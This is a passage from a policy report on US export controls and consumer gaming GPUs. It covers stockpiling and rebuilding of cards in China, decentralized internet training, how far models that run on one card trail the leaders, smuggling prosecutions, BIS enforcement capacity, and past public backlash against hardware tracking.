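| Massive investment | Very large legal imports, with broad access to the market | Implausible, because BIS would probably respond; useful as an upper bound |
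| Improved enforcement | Fewer legal imports, so the buyers also have to smuggle | Shows how far better policy could shrink the stockpile |

A well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement would cut the total by about two thirds.

Gaming cards are attractive because they are cheap. IAPS estimated that a top gaming card cost less than a tenth as much as a data center GPU and had three to six times the theoretical speed per dollar. More recent prices fit that range, since a B300 costs about 3.5 times as much per H100-equivalent as an RTX 5090.

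Gaming cards' cost advantage shrinks in real training. IAPS estimated that a data center GPU would train large models about three times as fast as a gaming card in 2025 and five times as fast in 2035. A gaming card at a tenth of the price would therefore do about three times as much training per dollar spent on chips in 2025, but only twice as much in 2035. Higher electricity use also offsets part of the saving. Nvidia rates the RTX 5090 at 575 watts and the H100 at 700, so at a third of the speed the gaming card would use about 2.5 times as much electricity for the same work.

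IAPS concluded that the stockpile could be used to replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model with as much computing as IAPS expected GPT-5 to use. A rough calculation supports the first claim. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts GPT-4's training at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations. Suppose an H100 sustains 30% of its peak 16-bit speed, as Epoch assumes for a large data center, and a gaming card trains a third as fast. Each card then contributes about 100 trillion operations per second, and 100,000 cards would finish in about 23 days. Grok 4, a leading model that xAI released in July 2025, took roughly 30 times as much computing as GPT-4, so a million cards would need about ten weeks to train it.

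Those times assume that one operator has installed all the cards in buildings with good connections between them. A million RTX 5090s would cost about $2 billion at the launch price and draw 575 megawatts, not counting cooling. The installation would be a data center built with consumer chips, and inspectors could find it with the methods they would use for any large data center.

IAPS also listed practical obstacles. Gaming cards come in bulky, fan-cooled cases, Nvidia's driver license forbids most data center use, and buyers would get little support from the maker. IAPS considered these obstacles manageable with a lot of engineering work. Even then, it expected the stockpile to supply at most about a fifth as much computing power as China's own AI chips, so China would still fall short of the leading developers.

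### What happened after the forecast

IAPS expected the incentive to stockpile consumer GPUs to depend mainly on the alternatives: Chinese-made chips, smuggled data center GPUs and computing power rented from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's total. The median matches the raw speed of about 1.6 million RTX 5090s, a number on the scale that IAPS thought might take a determined buyer ten years to collect.

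Washington then opened a legal route with its January 2026 rule on H200 sales. A later IAPS study, *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, put maximum sales at about 890,000 chips. Together, these would match the raw speed of 2.1 million RTX 5090s and have far more memory. Sales at that level would raise China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 baseline. Some Chinese data centers were already selling off their RTX 4090 D cards in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs*.

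The incentive could return, though. In November 2026 BIS restricted the sale of advanced chips to foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies, and the pending defense bill may limit sales of data center chips to China. If the United States closes those routes but keeps the exemption for gaming cards, the cards will become a more important legal source of American computing power.

### What IAPS recommended

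Most of IAPS's advice is for sellers and regulators and would not affect someone buying one card. It advised BIS to keep the data center marketing test for now, because designers can build around any technical definition that anyone has proposed, and to look for a technical replacement over time. BIS should also:

- monitor how many gaming cards go to countries of concern and what buyers do with them
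- refuse license exceptions to companies on US restricted lists, and to companies closely tied to them
- refuse exceptions for any future gaming card that is highly suitable for large AI work
- require exporters to investigate their customers properly as a condition of using an exception

IAPS asked Congress to raise BIS's annual budget from $191 million to the $223 million the agency had requested, because BIS was short of staff and relied on outdated tools.

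IAPS's advice to chipmakers would reach further into the consumer market. It suggested voiding warranties and ending support for gaming cards that buyers put in data centers, and making gaming cards more clearly different from data center GPUs. Losing a warranty would not deter a buyer who expects to save billions of dollars. A design difference is harder to ignore, and Nvidia has since introduced one in its RTX 5090 D cards for China. Chinese gamers also lose some performance, so this recommendation has the clearest drawback for ordinary owners.

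### Why home connections are too slow for ordinary training

Besides stockpiling consumer cards in one place, developers can train on cards that stay in people's homes and are connected over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this community-driven approach from large companies' practice of spreading one run over several of their own sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* illustrates the corporate version with a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen data centers thousands of kilometers apart, which would involve no consumer devices.

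Chips in a training run have to keep their copies of the model identical. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes how the chips process a batch of text, make a small improvement to the model and share that update with each other before they continue. In a single data center, they repeat this cycle several times a second.

Epoch worked out what would happen if home computers trained a model like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, in the same way. Home connections typically upload at about 60 megabits per second. Each update has to go out and come back, with 32 bits for every parameter:

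2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

DeepSeek-V3's training took about 235,000 updates, so communication alone would take about 5,000 years.

Researchers have found two main ways to shorten this. One is to synchronize less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each computer trains alone on many batches, then shares only the combined change. Its developers went up to 500 batches between exchanges with a small loss of quality, which would cut 5,000 years to about 10.

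Participants can also reduce communication by sending less data in each update. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections. Each participant trained on 30 batches before sharing an update. The software divided the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. Each block therefore took 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a reduction of about 146 times. Each computer saved what it had left out and added most of it to the next update, so that information was delayed rather than lost.

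Together, these steps cut communication by a factor of nearly 4,400. They would reduce the 5,000 years in the DeepSeek example to a little over one. For Covenant-72B, one participant's update was about 2 gigabytes, which a 60-megabit-per-second connection can upload in less than five minutes.

Memory is then a bigger obstacle than bandwidth. Standard training stores four numbers for each parameter: its value, its gradient and two running averages used to update it. At 4 bytes per number, a model with 72 billion parameters needs 1,152 gigabytes, the memory of 36 RTX 5090s. Each Covenant participant needed enough memory to train a full copy of the model, which few households could supply.

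### The largest runs so far

A common approximation for comparing these runs is that training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token of text, 2 to make a prediction and 4 to work out the corrections.

| Run | Model size (parameters) | Tokens | Operations | Share of Grok 4's computing | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 0.01% | Approved contributors, with up to 112 H100s in total |
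| Consilience (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 0.05% | Approved contributors |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 0.08% | Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200s |

The last two runs come close to 0.1% of frontier scale, the figure Astral Codex Ten gave in 2026. Their share of the current frontier is smaller, because the comparison uses Grok 4, from July 2025, and developers have trained larger models since.

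Covenant-72B shows that strangers can train a large model together without trusting each other. Anyone with the hardware could join or leave during training. A validator program tested whether each contribution improved the model, picked the best ones for each round and used a blockchain to pay participants. About 20 took part, each with eight B200 data center GPUs, according to the newsletter issue *ImportAI 449* (2026).

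Eight B200s have a combined TPP of about 288,000, so each participant alone would have exceeded the draft treaty's cluster limit of 16 H100s. A rule aimed at data center hardware would therefore have covered the largest internet run of early 2026 without applying to gaming PCs.

The finished model performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data center and released in 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B and 32.7% for INTELLECT-1. Llama 2 did better on several tests of common sense. Lidin and colleagues point out that the comparison is not fully controlled, because the models were trained on different data.

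The result looks weaker beside leading developers' progress. Epoch AI estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. Training Llama 2 70B took about 8.4 × 10^23 operations. On that trend, a team working almost three years later should have matched it with less than a hundredth of the computing, but Covenant-72B used more than half. Its developers were mainly testing a way to train a model cooperatively, so better-chosen data might have helped a great deal. Even so, groups that train over the internet seem to benefit much less from efficiency gains than the best-funded companies do.

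### Could gaming cards join in?

Pluralis, a company that develops internet training, has a method better suited to gaming cards than Covenant's. It gives each participant a few of the model's layers, the successive stages that process text, instead of a full copy. A card with little memory can then help train a model much larger than it could hold. The participants must constantly exchange intermediate results, so Pluralis compresses those results by up to 100 times. It has trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way, and a 7.5-billion-parameter model through a volunteer network.

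Splitting a model's layers across computers becomes more practical as the model grows. Doubling the model's width, the number of values each layer passes to the next, doubles the data the computers must exchange but quadruples the calculations, so each computer spends a smaller share of its time waiting for data.

Reinforcement learning may suit gaming cards even better. In this later stage of training, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts and the developer adjusts the model to favor the successful ones. Computers can generate the attempts without communicating with each other, and they can use a slightly outdated version of the model. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way for INTELLECT-2, which improved an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The machines that generated attempts did four times as much computing as those that updated the model.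 A model of that size fits on one RTX 5090 when compressed to half a byte per parameter.

Gaming cards can contribute to training, but the known examples are small. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that no core technical obstacle remains, even though internet connections are 100 to 1,000 times slower than those in a data center. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and its experiments support it only for models with a few billion parameters.

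### How far internet training could grow

Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the largest conventional runs in data centers grew fivefold a year. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years, around the middle of 2031.

Epoch doubts that the trend can last that long, because these projects would struggle to find enough computing power. The biggest active network in late 2025 delivered about 9 × 10^17 useful operations per second, roughly 1/300 as many as a leading data center. The protein-simulation project Folding@home, which gives some idea of how much people might contribute, reached 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second at its peak. A network of that size could do 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, enough to train a model on GPT-4's scale but only about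 1/30 of what a model on Grok 4's scale would need.

People have built about $30 billion of equipment to earn money from Bitcoin, and Epoch calculates that the same sum would buy an AI data center able to train a model with 3 × 10^27 operations. But Bitcoin miners now use specialized machines, not home PCs. If payments drew enough people into AI training to reach that scale, many of them would probably buy dedicated AI hardware too, and a rule on data center chips would cover it.

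Adding participants also makes training less efficient. In tests of DiLoCo, going from one group of computers to eight meant that reaching the same quality took 1.5 times as much computing. Epoch extrapolates from that pattern that 10,000 groups would need six times as much. Extending it further gives about 15 times as much for a million participants and more than 40 times for the hundreds of millions of devices in Plan A's estimate. Nobody has tested training at close to these scales, and better methods could reduce the loss. Still, even a tenfold increase would raise Plan A's estimate from 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers to 50 to 100%.

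Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider it unlikely that anyone will ever train very powerful models, by the standards of the time, across large numbers of home computers. Epoch AI thinks that frontier-scale training over the internet is technically feasible but that developers probably won't assemble enough computing power for it this decade. The two views are closer than they sound, because most of the unused AI computing power Epoch counts is in data center chips that sit idle for part of the day, rather than home computers.

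Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) makes the much stronger claim that independent contributors are already training frontier-scale models, citing another Pluralis run in June 2026. The growth rates suggest that such projects are gaining ground, but runs at a thousandth of Grok 4's scale are not frontier-scale.

For now, training is a poor reason to control home computers. Signs that this may be changing would include successful training runs on gaming cards alone for models above about 30 billion parameters, and growth in the number of participants from dozens to many thousands without a large loss of efficiency.

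### How far models on one gaming card trail the best

Running a trained model doesn't require multiple cards if the model fits on one. In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best downloadable models that fit on a single gaming card with the best models of any kind, and estimated how long the downloadable models took, on average, to match the leading models' performance.

| Measure | What it covers | Average lag |
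|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combined score that includes both tests above | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers | 12.4 months |

EXAONE 4.0 32B, which the South Korean company LG released in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024, when it was among the best models in the world.

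Epoch calculates its size limit from the graphics card's memory. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, or 29.8 gibibytes, the unit that software uses. About 6.6 gibibytes hold the model's working record of the conversation, and 2 go to other software. The rest can hold a model of roughly 40 billion parameters, compressed to about 0.54 bytes each. By the same method, an RTX 4090 can hold a model of about 27 billion parameters.

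A model that fits in a graphics card's memory also runs quickly. Forty billion parameters take up about 21.6 gigabytes, and the RTX 5090 can read that much memory about 83 times a second. It could therefore generate up to 83 tokens a second, much faster than anyone reads.

Long tasks reduce the size of model that a consumer card can run. Models that reason step by step can write 20,000 tokens in one answer, and the record of such a conversation takes about 15 gibibytes of memory. That would leave room for only about 25 billion parameters on an RTX 5090, though compressing the record would recover some of the space.

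The lag in real use is probably longer than the table suggests, because developers often tune small models for well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 tests, found a similar effect among downloadable models of all sizes. They trailed the best closed models by 4 to 6 months on public tests but by 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. If the same gap applies to small models, the lag for a gaming card would be closer to 10 to 16 months.

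The best downloadable models have also become too large for home hardware. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 they have trailed closed models by only four months on average, but that short lag is a poor guide to what one card can run. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, the parameters would fill the memory of 44 RTX 5090s.

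In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk to AI engineers, Osman (2026) forecast that in roughly 18 months one RTX 5090 would run the equivalent of GLM 5.2, a large downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Large downloadable models are already a few months behind the leading models, so the forecast implies that what one RTX 5090 can run lags the leaders by nearly two years. This is one practitioner's forecast, but it suggests that Epoch's 2025 range for this lag may be too short for current models.

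Phones are further behind. Google's Gemma 4 E4B, a 2026 model that runs on a phone, matches the score OpenAI's GPT-4o achieved about two years earlier on a test of short programming problems. The test is narrow, and a phone would do much worse on long or complicated work.

### What small amounts of computing can do

Researchers who worry about AI models run at home are mostly concerned about misuse. People can run a downloaded model without a company monitoring for dangerous requests, and the developer cannot withdraw it. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples. Fine-tuning can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and it takes far less computing than training a model from scratch.

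Cyberattacks provide the clearest recent evidence. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of findings on downloadable models, includes an October 2026 experiment with Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Firefox's developers publish the code for security fixes before the updates reach users. The model turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim. Epoch also found that GLM-5.3 trailed the best closed models in cyber ability by 6 to 7 months.

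The experiment did not show that a gaming card could do the same. If models that run on home hardware trail the best closed models by 6 to 12 months, a home model should match GLM-5.3 within about half a year. Osman's slower estimate would put that in 2028. Cyber abilities may take longer than others to reach a gaming card, because the model has to keep a lot of code in memory at once.

Gaming cards are particularly economical for generating text, which depends mainly on memory bandwidth. An RTX 5090 at its launch price provides bandwidth for about $1.10 per gigabyte per second, while an H100 at its 2025 price costs more than eight times as much for the same bandwidth. In a test by Doubleword, a company that sells AI computing, consumer cards produced tokens at half the cost of H100s (*Chasing Cheap Tokens*). The test used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, so it does not show that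 gaming cards would be cheaper for models that need several cards.

### Why limits on training clusters miss this use

A limit on how many chips people can combine does not affect someone with one gaming card. Someone with 37 RTX 5090s, the most the draft treaty would allow without registration, could run 37 separate copies of a model. The limit restricts how many copies one owner can run, but not how capable each copy is.

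Limits on training have an indirect effect, since nobody can download a model that no developer could train. But a fixed limit weakens as methods improve. The draft treaty would cap training at 10^24 operations, about 600 times less than Grok 4 used. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability kept falling sixfold each year, developers could match Grok 4 under the cap about three and a half years after its release, in early 2029. Neither the cap nor the treaty's restrictions on AI research would affect models that people have already downloaded.

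Aarne and Petrie conclude that international rules could probably exempt consumer GPUs, as long as governments prevent anyone from stockpiling them and discourage designs useful for large clusters. They accept that malicious users would still have enough computing power to fine-tune and run models. They tolerate this mainly because such users would probably not have access to the weights (parameters) of a powerful model.

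The conclusion therefore depends heavily on who can get the model weights. If developers keep their strongest models private and secure, a criminal with a gaming card can run little that is dangerous. But if companies continue to publish models only months behind the best, Aarne and Petrie's assumption fails for every model small enough to run at home, whatever rules apply to the card.

Aarne and Petrie also explain that adding restrictions to new gaming cards would not solve the problem, because governments could not practically recall the cards people already own and a malicious user could buy an old one. They expect governments to rely on police and intelligence agencies, with help from AI, to stop small-scale misuse.

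One milder proposal is a small tax on consumer chips that can run any software or that have fast network connections. Most game consoles already make it hard for owners to run any software they choose, and their buyers accept this. PC owners would object much more strongly to such limits, because that freedom is a large part of why they buy a PC.

The better time to control this risk is before a developer publishes a model. A company can test whether a model gives useful help with cyberattacks and, if it does, decide not to release the weights. That affects one company without restricting anyone's hardware. Software makers can also reduce the harm from published models. In the Firefox case, shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering the update would give attackers less time to use the fix, whether they ran their model on a gaming card or in a data center.

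## Market and enforcement records: gaming cards in China's AI supply

Workshops in China take Nvidia's top gaming cards apart and rebuild them for AI servers. Reporters have interviewed people in the trade, and sellers openly quote prices, but nobody has published a reliable count of the rebuilt cards. Smuggling of data center GPUs is far better documented and is the subject of the largest American prosecutions.

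### Cards rebuilt for servers

The rebuilding trade became public soon after US controls reached the RTX 4090 in late 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090* described a factory that a Baidu forum user had visited. Workers there moved the graphics chip and memory from each gaming card to a new circuit board with a blower, a cooler that pushes hot air out of the machine. Gaming cards usually have large fans that spread heat around the case, which works badly when several cards sit side by side.

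By 2025 production lines were also rebuilding the RTX 5090 for AI servers. Up to eight rebuilt cards fit in one server, and each can draw 600 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090s get ready to blow with AI-focused makeovers in China*. A full server has the raw speed of about 3.4 H100s, but its cards lack Nvidia's fast links.

Factories want the full RTX 5090 rather than the slower version Nvidia made for China because the full card keeps its AI speed, according to Wccftech's *A huge inventory of GeForce RTX 5090*. That makes these cards harder to account for than the RTX 4090s, which Chinese shops sold legally before the controls.

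Some workshops also add memory. TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 modded with 48GB VRAM sells for $3400* describes an RTX 4090 with its memory doubled from 24 to 48 gigabytes. By Epoch AI's method for calculating what fits on a GPU, this raises the largest model the card can hold from about 27 billion parameters to about 70 billion. The added memory doesn't change the card's TPP, the number that regulators look at, so a buyer can turn a card that met the export limits into a much better machine for running AI models.

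### What Gamers Nexus found

The most detailed account of the trade is *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET*, which the American hardware reviewer Gamers Nexus first released as a video in August 2025. The team spent about three weeks in Hong Kong, Taiwan and several mainland Chinese cities and recorded more than 12 hours of interviews. They spoke to middlemen, repair shops, university staff and people who used the chips, as well as a buyer in the United States who stripped video cards and shipped the graphics chips to Chinese companies, which breaks US export law.

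Several people answered one of Gamers Nexus's questions with the same Chinese idiom, which means to keep one eye open and one closed. The phrase suits a trade that is illegal only on the US side. US law forbids the unlicensed export, but replacing a card's circuit board is ordinary work for a repair shop in China. Gamers Nexus stresses that such shops are not part of a smuggling ring. They repair whatever customers bring in, sometimes including controlled GPUs.

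The interviews are strong evidence that the supply chain exists from end to end, because each person led the team to at least one other. It is hard to estimate the chain's size from them, because a reporter who follows introductions meets people who know each other and can't tell how many others there are. Gamers Nexus put the market at billions of dollars a year, but that figure covers high-end AI GPUs in general. At the prices reported elsewhere, a billion dollars would buy about 290,000 rebuilt RTX 4090s or about 23,000 of Nvidia's B300 data center chips, so the total is little help in estimating gaming card sales.

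### Prices and numbers

Prices are easier to find than quantities. The table sets the reported prices of rebuilt cards beside those of unmodified hardware.

| Product | Memory | Price | Price per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090, rebuilt | 48 GB | about $3,400 | about $71 |
| RTX 4090 D, rebuilt and resold by data centers | 48 GB | about $2,735 to $5,470 | about $57 to $114 |
| RTX 5090, US launch price | 32 GB | $1,999 | about $62 |
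| H100, 2025 | 80 GB | about $31,000 | about $390 |

A rebuilt card costs about as much per gigabyte of memory as a new RTX 5090. Because each rebuilt card has more memory, a given model fits on fewer cards and less data has to pass between them. An H100 costs three to seven times as much per gigabyte, but it reads its memory more than three times as fast as an RTX 4090.

The second row comes from data centers that had bought more cards than they could rent out. Tom's Hardware, citing the Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes, reported that such centers need to use more than 70 to 75% of their capacity to make a profit but were using less than 20%. Tech Critter's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090D 48GB dumped by Chinese data centers* adds that a few companies found they could earn much more by selling the cards than renting them out. Both articles rely on the same DigiTimes report, so they count as one piece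 of evidence. It suggests that some Chinese companies bought gaming cards in bulk and had too many by 2025.

The evidence for quantities is much weaker. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of GeForce RTX 5090 cards* bases its headline on a video from Bilibili, a Chinese video site. A video can show a busy production line, but not how long the line runs or how many others there are. If the true number were 10,000, the cards would have the raw speed of about 4,200 H100s, less than 1% of the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI gives as its median estimate for chips smuggled to China through 2025. Gaming cards would have to number in the hundreds of thousands to be significant by comparison.

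Seizures would not show the size of the trade either. A seizure of 500 cards may be most of that month's trade or a tiny part of it, and seizures also rise when customs officers search harder. Estimating the trade would require figures that companies do not publish, such as Nvidia's sales of each gaming chip to each board maker and the board makers' sales to each distributor. Comparing those figures with the number of cards that gamers register or use would show how many had gone elsewhere.

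### The larger trade in servers

Investigators have had more success measuring the flow of data center chips, because there are few buyers and the shipments are valuable. The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that was once one of Nvidia's bigger customers. American officials became suspicious when the number of chips it imported did not match the capacity of its known data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. They could make that comparison because a data center has a known size and power supply. Nobody can do the same for a distributor of gaming cards, whose stock is supposed to end up in people's homes.

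Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after that, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Apple reportedly paid $51,000 to $55,000 per chip for complete racks. At that price, $787 million would buy about 15,000 B300s, which together have the raw speed of nearly 90,000 RTX 5090s.

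Restricted chips reach China through channels other than Megaspeed. Connor (2026), in *$4.6 billion NVIDIA importer linked to supply network*, reported in September on an investigation into how they kept reaching Chinese research institutions. Chinese companies also bought data center chips through their own subsidiaries abroad. Many in the industry thought this was allowed until BIS said otherwise in May 2026. *US closes loophole*, from Tom's Hardware, cites an estimate that companies acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips this way. With data center chips available on that scale, the trade in gaming cards probably serves smaller buyers and those who mainly want to run finished models cheaply.

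### What prosecutors have charged

The criminal cases are consistent with this. Gamers Nexus recounts that in August 2025 federal agents arrested two Chinese nationals in California, whom the Justice Department accused of smuggling tens of millions of dollars' worth of GPUs. The department's announcement highlighted the H100. In December 2025 the department announced that a company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a Texas case over at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. The largest case is from March 2026, when prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro over the sale of about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia.

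None of these cases rests on gaming cards alone, partly because a server is worth so much more than a gaming card. At Epoch AI's estimated price, the chips in a server with eight B300s are worth about $344,000, as much as 172 RTX 5090s at their launch price. Prosecutors with limited time will take the server case, which also has a better paper trail. The shortage of gaming-card prosecutions therefore partly reflects prosecutors' priorities and is very weak evidence of how many cards people smuggle.

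### BIS's staff and budget

BIS is a small agency for the job. It had 585 funded positions in fiscal 2024, up from 403 in 2013, according to GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency. Those positions cover every controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts, and include license processing. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and worked out its staffing needs one budget at a time. Much of the recent growth went to export controls on Russia and a new office that protects communications technology.

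| Fiscal year | Budget | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $191 million | 585 |
| 2026, requested | $303 million | 830 |
| 2026, enacted | $235 million | |
| 2027, requested | $450 million | 1,077 |

For 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) sought $106 million to hire more agents at home and more than double the number of export control officers abroad. Congress approved $235 million in total, according to *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026). That is more than the $223 million IAPS had urged, but less than a third of the value of Megaspeed's imports after the cut-off. For 2027, BIS wants 290 more enforcement agents, 57 people to develop leads and prosecute cases, and 38 specialized engineers, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*.

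Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee that new agents at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The request is $215 million above the 2026 budget. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay BIS $36 million over shipments to Huawei, which BIS says were worth about $72 million and ran for four years, until September 2024. BIS would need about six settlements of that size every year to cover the increase. Fines that large come from large companies with assets and a reputation to protect. A small reseller of graphics cards has neither, so catching one costs BIS more than it collects in fines.

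Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that penalties before the Trump administration had been "anemic" (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). He was requesting funding for the agency, but the Bosch case does show that BIS now enforces its rules on foreign-made goods as well as American exports.

### Nvidia's checks on its customers

Sellers do much of the checking themselves. In July 2026 Nvidia cut its list of authorized customers in Asia after pressure from Washington, sent inspectors into the field and phoned customers to check whether their businesses were genuine, according to *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales, 2026). Nvidia later continued this policy by demanding that foreign cloud companies install location software.

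These measures concern AI chips, which Nvidia sells to a fairly short list of server makers and cloud companies. Nvidia could press the makers of gaming cards, which depend on it for chips, to limit bulk orders. Tom's Hardware, in its 2025 article on the rebuilt RTX 5090s, had seen no sign that Nvidia was investigating that trade.

Nvidia's incentives also differ between the two markets. The company can lose its export licenses and face hearings in Congress over a smuggled server, but it has so far faced almost no consequences when gaming cards end up in Chinese servers.

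### What the Megaspeed listing left open

BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List in November 2026. Sellers need a license to supply a listed company, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. The agency cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim that diversion had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). It had opened its investigation in 2024. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four government departments had wanted the listing for months (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Megaspeed*, 2026).

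*Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026) reported that the listing barred Megaspeed from American-made semiconductors. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, objected that Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. A listing covers goods "subject to" US export rules, and a foreign-made chip is subject to them only if one of several foreign direct product rules applies. These rules extend US controls to goods made abroad with American technology. BIS can attach a broad version to a listed company, as it did in October 2023 when it listed two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*). It did not attach one to Megaspeed. McGuire concluded that the listing had "ZERO effect" and did not know whether the omission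 was a mistake or deliberate (Raw Story, *'Zero effect!' Expert spots critical flaw in Trump admin's toothless chips crackdown*, 2026).

That conclusion is probably too strong for the most powerful chips. BIS has a separate foreign direct product rule for advanced chips in 3A090, and Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept that rule's worldwide reach in the November rule on remote access. An H100 made in Taiwan is therefore subject to US rules wherever it goes, and the listing arguably covers it. Even if it does not, the November rule requires a license to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand, as McGuire himself acknowledged.

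Neither rule covers chips below the 3A090 limits. *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (Shilov, 2026) identifies this gap. An RTX 5080 or RTX 4090 D made in Taiwan and shipped to Megaspeed from a warehouse in Asia would generally fall outside both rules. Either card would need a license if shipped from California, because everything exported from the United States is subject to US export rules.

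The gap matters less than it sounds for a company that was buying Nvidia's newest servers, because ten thousand RTX 5080s have the raw speed of about 2,300 H100s but lack the memory and links that make a server valuable. Still, a blacklisted cloud company could legally fill racks with them. BIS could close the gap by adding the missing provision. Unlike any change to the performance thresholds, this would restrict one suspect buyer's access to gaming cards without affecting gamers.

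### A few thousand buildings or millions of cards

Enforcement would have to cover far more graphics cards than data centers. Synergy Research Group counted 1,136 data centers run by the largest cloud companies at the end of 2024. Smaller operators such as Megaspeed raise the number of buildings worth checking to perhaps 3,000. Jon Peddie Research counted about 34.7 million desktop graphics cards shipped in 2024 alone.

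If inspectors spent 80 hours a year on each of 3,000 data centers, the work would take about 133 people at 1,800 working hours each, fewer than half the agents BIS wants to hire for 2027. If 3% of new graphics cards, or about a million a year, were powerful enough to need a license for China, spending one hour on each would take about 580 people, nearly all of BIS's 2024 staff. That would not cover cards sold in earlier years.

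Inspection hours spent on gaming cards would also be much less useful. Eight B300s missing from a data center have the combined raw speed of 20 H100s. A missing RTX 5090 has less than half the raw speed of one H100, and the usual explanation will be that somebody sold it.

Enforcement agents would have less work if they checked only distributors' bulk orders. If 10,000 cards a year left the retail market in lots of 100, a handful of agents could investigate the 100 orders. Smugglers could respond by buying smaller lots from more shops, but this would raise their costs and leave more traces. Agents would miss buyers who collect cards one at a time, like the one Gamers Nexus met in the United States, but such buyers cannot supply a large data center quickly.

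## Public reaction to controls on personal hardware: polls, campaigns and comments

Nobody seems to have polled the public about tracking home computers or limiting how powerful they can be. The nearest poll, from June 2026, found that 60% of likely US voters favored checks on exported AI chips, but its question did not mention personal hardware. The other evidence, from campaigns, the trade press and comment threads, shows that some owners would object strongly, but not how many.

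### Intel's serial number

In January 1999 Intel announced that every Pentium III, its new PC processor, would carry a unique serial number. By default, the chip would reveal the number to any website that requested it. Owners could turn the feature off, but it came back on whenever the computer restarted. The number was meant to make online shopping safer by helping websites verify their customers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel to Let Users Permanently Disable Tracking*.

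On January 25, the privacy groups Electronic Privacy Information Center and Privacy International joined the company Junkbusters in announcing a boycott. Their logo changed Intel's slogan, "Intel Inside", to "Big Brother Inside". CNNMoney's *Intel reacts to privacy issue* (1999) reported that Junkbusters' president, Jason Catlett, called the feature "toxic to privacy" because people assumed they were anonymous online. Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman, had already urged Intel to reconsider.

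Intel backed down within hours. It promised software that would keep the number off unless the owner turned it on, and offered the same software to people who already had the chip.

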